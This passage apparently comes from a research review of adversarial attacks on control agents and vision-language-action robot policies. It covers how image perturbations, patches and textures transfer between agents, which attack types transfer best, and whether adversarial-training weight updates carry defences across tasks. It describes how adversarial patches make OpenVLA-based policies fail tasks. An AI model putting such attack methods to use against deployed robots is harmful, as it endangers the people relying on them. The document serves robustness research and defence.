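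The transfer test used Reacher Easy, in which a simulated arm has to reach a target. The researchers measured the shortfall as a fraction of the maximum score of 1,000, averaged over perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.16 per value. Perturbations from Dreamer-InfoNCE produced the average shortfall of about 0.76 mentioned earlier, which means an average score of about 235, and those from Dreamer produced the 0.55. Each source's perturbations caused almost the same shortfall in all three target agents.

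Part of this shortfall would occur without any transfer. Across ten tasks from the same collection, random noise alone gave average shortfalls of 0.18 to 0.40, depending on the agent. The choice of source agent also mattered far more than the choice of target. The agents may share weaknesses that Dreamer-InfoNCE's perturbations exploit especially well. But the largest perturbations change pixel values by up to 41 grey levels, and some patterns of that size might disrupt any agent.

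Perturbations aimed at an agent's value estimate or at the randomness of its choices transferred best, and those that made the observation conflict with the agent's own prediction transferred worst. The researchers suggest that the first two kinds exploit failures that are less specific to one agent. This is plausible, because any agent that solves the task has to tell good positions from bad ones, but agents may represent their predictions differently.

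A simpler explanation may be that lowering the value estimate and randomising the action transfer better because they are stronger attacks to begin with. When the researchers attacked agents directly, the first did the most harm in 32 of 80 combinations of agent and task and the second in 28, while creating a conflict with the prediction did the most harm in only 4. Comparing the transferred harm with the direct harm for each kind of attack would help to separate these explanations.

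### A few directions tied to the value estimate

The 32 directions that Wang and colleagues used against the walking robot also help show whether the changes that harm one agent lie in a small part of input space. They are the directions that best fit 600 perturbations, each of which lowered the agent's value estimate on one frame. The method is much like finding Korkmaz's principal sensitive direction, but it uses perturbations instead of gradients and finds many directions instead of one. The search for perturbations used normalised steps, so the perturbations should have had similar lengths, which makes the result less likely to depend on a few very sensitive frames.

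The researchers also did this for Pong and Crafter, a survival game. Depending on the task, 28 to 40 of the 12,288 directions contained 95% of the perturbations' energy (their total squared length).

Their explanation starts from the chain rule. The gradient of the value estimate with respect to the image is

∇V(image) = (encoder's Jacobian)ᵀ · ∇V(internal state)

where the Jacobian describes how each part of the internal state responds to each pixel. If the Jacobian were the same on every frame, the gradients could span no more dimensions than the internal state has. In a real encoder it varies, so gradients from different frames could together span many more. Wang and colleagues therefore also rely on neighbouring frames being similar. The small number of directions may say as much about the similarity of the frames as about the value estimate.

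The choice of directions affects the agent's behaviour. In the earlier comparison of controls, the same search did much less harm to the walking robot when it used 32 random directions or 32 directions tied to immediate reward. Searching over all the pixels to target the value estimate lowered the reward by 12.61%, compared with 26.07% for the search confined to 32 directions. A larger search space should allow a lower value estimate on any single frame, but the harm over an episode depends on the combined effect of the changed actions. Similarly, in JamesBond, a fixed elastic-net direction did more harm than a new one for each state.

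One fixed perturbation was sometimes almost as harmful as an adaptive attack that could recombine the 32 directions on every frame. The fixed perturbation lowered the walking robot's reward by 23.25%, and both attacks lowered reward in Crafter by 29.70%. In Pong, the fixed perturbation had little effect, while the adaptive attack cut the score from 21 to 3. Each figure is an average over only five episodes.

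These results concern directions shared between frames. Wang and colleagues trained one agent per task and did not compare directions across agents. If two agents were unrelated, about 0.26% of the energy of one agent's perturbations would lie within the other's 32 directions. A much higher share would be direct evidence that the agents share sensitive directions.

### VLAs that start from the same pretrained model

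Most VLAs begin as vision-language models trained on large collections of images and text. Developers then fine-tune them on robot demonstrations. Two policies for different tasks can therefore have much in common before either learns to control a robot.

*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) comes closest to Korkmaz's transfers between games. It tests OpenVLA, a public VLA, on four suites of ten tasks from the simulation benchmark LIBERO. Each suite (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long) has its own fine-tuned policy. The researchers computed adversarial patches on the Long policy and tested them on the other three. The patches visibly cover a small part of the camera image. The most effective patch made all four policies fail every time. On Spatial, Object and Goal, failure rates were 15% to 29% with a random-noise patch and 12% to 21%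 without a patch.

This transfer is very strong, but it may rely on features that people can see. Some patches looked like the joints of a robot arm. A false arm could mislead any policy that uses the image to locate the real arm, much as a false ball misleads a Pong policy.

Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how much transfer the pretrained model alone can produce. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, they computed patches on Prismatic-7B, the vision-language model behind OpenVLA, without using a robot policy. OpenVLA's average success rate was 68.8% without a patch, 49.0% with a random patch and 32.9% with the strongest adversarial one. At least part of OpenVLA's weakness to these patches must therefore come from pretraining.

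Patches from less closely related models did less harm. LLaVA-1.5 has the same language network as OpenVLA but a different image encoder, and its best patches reduced OpenVLA's success rate to 43.8%. PaliGemma differs in both, and its patches were no more harmful than random ones (48.7%). PaliGemma's patches also had almost no effect on π0.5, a VLA built from PaliGemma, which had a success rate of 93.6% with them and 94.6% with a random patch. The patches may have been weak, so their failure against OpenVLA is weak evidence that a common origin matters. Pang and colleagues attribute π0.5's resistance to extensive retraining and to the way it refines its actions in several steps.

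Perturbations can also transfer between VLAs with different pretrained models. *UniTexture* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) changed the surface texture of a plate or bowl in the simulated scene. Textures computed on π0.5 reduced OpenVLA's success rate to between 26% and 61%, compared with 53% to 80% for random-noise textures. Textures computed on OpenVLA had no such effect on π0.5, which succeeded 92% to 97% of the time, about the same as with noise.

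Results for the bowl in the Spatial suite suggest why the transfer was one-sided. OpenVLA succeeded 25% of the time with a texture computed on the attacked policy itself, 24% with one from the policy for the Goal suite and 26% with one from π0.5. All three textures were meant to push the arm upwards, but none did so consistently. Dai and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA performs poorly when an object's appearance changes. If many strong patterns disrupt a policy, perturbations from almost any source will seem to transfer to it.

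### Moving a defence from one task to another

If several policies have the same weakness, a defence learned for one of them might protect the rest. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, tested this with OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA that also has a separate policy for each LIBERO suite:

1. They continued training the image encoder of the Spatial policy on images with adversarial patches.
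2. They subtracted the encoder's old weights from its new ones.
3. They added the difference to the image encoder of the policy for Goal or Long, without training that policy any further.

They also tried a combined update, which averages the changes from Spatial and Object and scales the result up to their typical length. The table gives success rates with patches on both of the robot's cameras:

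| Policy and patches | No defence | Update from Spatial | Combined update | Its own adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, original patches | 22.2% | 87.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% |
| Goal, recomputed patches | 22.2% | 72.6% | 81.2% | 85.4% |
| Long, original patches | 10.0% | 68.6% | 79.4% | 85.2% |
| Long, recomputed patches | 10.0% | 34.6% | 46.6% | 43.8% |

Results with the original patches overstate the protection because the researchers computed those patches on the undefended policy. When they computed new patches for each defended policy, the Spatial update lost more than half of its gain in Long but still clearly helped in both suites. The update also lowered the success rate without patches from 97.2% to 93.0% in Goal and from 93.2% to 90.2% in Long.

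The protection did not extend to every attack. With the original OpenVLA, updates from training against one type of patch raised success under that type from 0% to 59.2% in Goal and 27.4% in Long. With the same updates, success under an attack on the policy's attention was only 2.0% in Goal and 0.8% in Long. Another defence protected the source policies against both attacks, and its updates also protected the target policies against both.

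On a physical robot with four tasks, printed patches reduced average success from 68.0% to 20.3%. An update from one other task raised it only to 27.5%, and a combined update from two tasks raised it to 45.8%.

### Shared weaknesses or a shared starting point?

The transferred defence shows that the image encoders had similar weaknesses after fine-tuning for different suites. These encoders had the same design and starting weights, so the result doesn't show that separately trained policies would develop the same weaknesses. Adding one network's weight changes to another makes sense only if corresponding weights play similar roles in both.

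Suppose the pretrained encoder responds to a harmful pattern with a strength of 1.0, and fine-tuning changes this to 1.1 in the source policy and 0.95 in the target. Adversarial training removes the source's response by subtracting 1.1. The same subtraction changes the target's response to −0.15, which is 84% weaker than before. An encoder trained from different random weights might be just as sensitive to the pattern but respond with the opposite sign, at −1.0. The subtraction would then change its response to −2.1, roughly doubling its sensitivity.

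The weight changes learned on Spatial and Object had a cosine similarity of only 0.094, even though they began from the same starting point. This is far more overlap than chance would produce between vectors with hundreds of millions of entries, but the two changes still point in largely different directions. Each change protected the policies for Goal and Long, so quite different changes to the encoder can provide similar protection.

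Korkmaz's 2022 test transferred directions between policies that had learned different games separately. The studies in this section hold more things fixed:

| Test | Task | Network design | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy* | Same | Same type of image encoder | Separate training runs |
| *ARB4WM* | Same | Largely the same | Separate training runs |
| Wang and colleagues | Same | Same | Same agent |
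| *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* | Different suites | Same | Same pretrained model |
| Pang and colleagues, main test | Pretrained model to robot policy | Largely the same | Same pretrained model |
| Dai and colleagues, between OpenVLA policies | Different suites | Same | Same pretrained model |
| Dai and colleagues, between OpenVLA and π0.5 | Same suite | Different | Different pretrained models |
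| *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, main test | Different suites | Same | Same pretrained model |

None of them repeats the 2022 test, because none combines different environments with weights that have no common origin. The LIBERO suites are also much more alike than two Atari games are. For example, Spatial and Goal use the same plate and bowl.

Researchers could repeat the experiment with existing kinds of policy, since *ARB4WM* already evaluates its agents on 20 tasks, including reaching, walking and balancing a pole. They could compute a perturbation on an agent for one task, add it to the observations of an agent for another, and compare the resulting harm with the harm from a shuffled version of the same perturbation.
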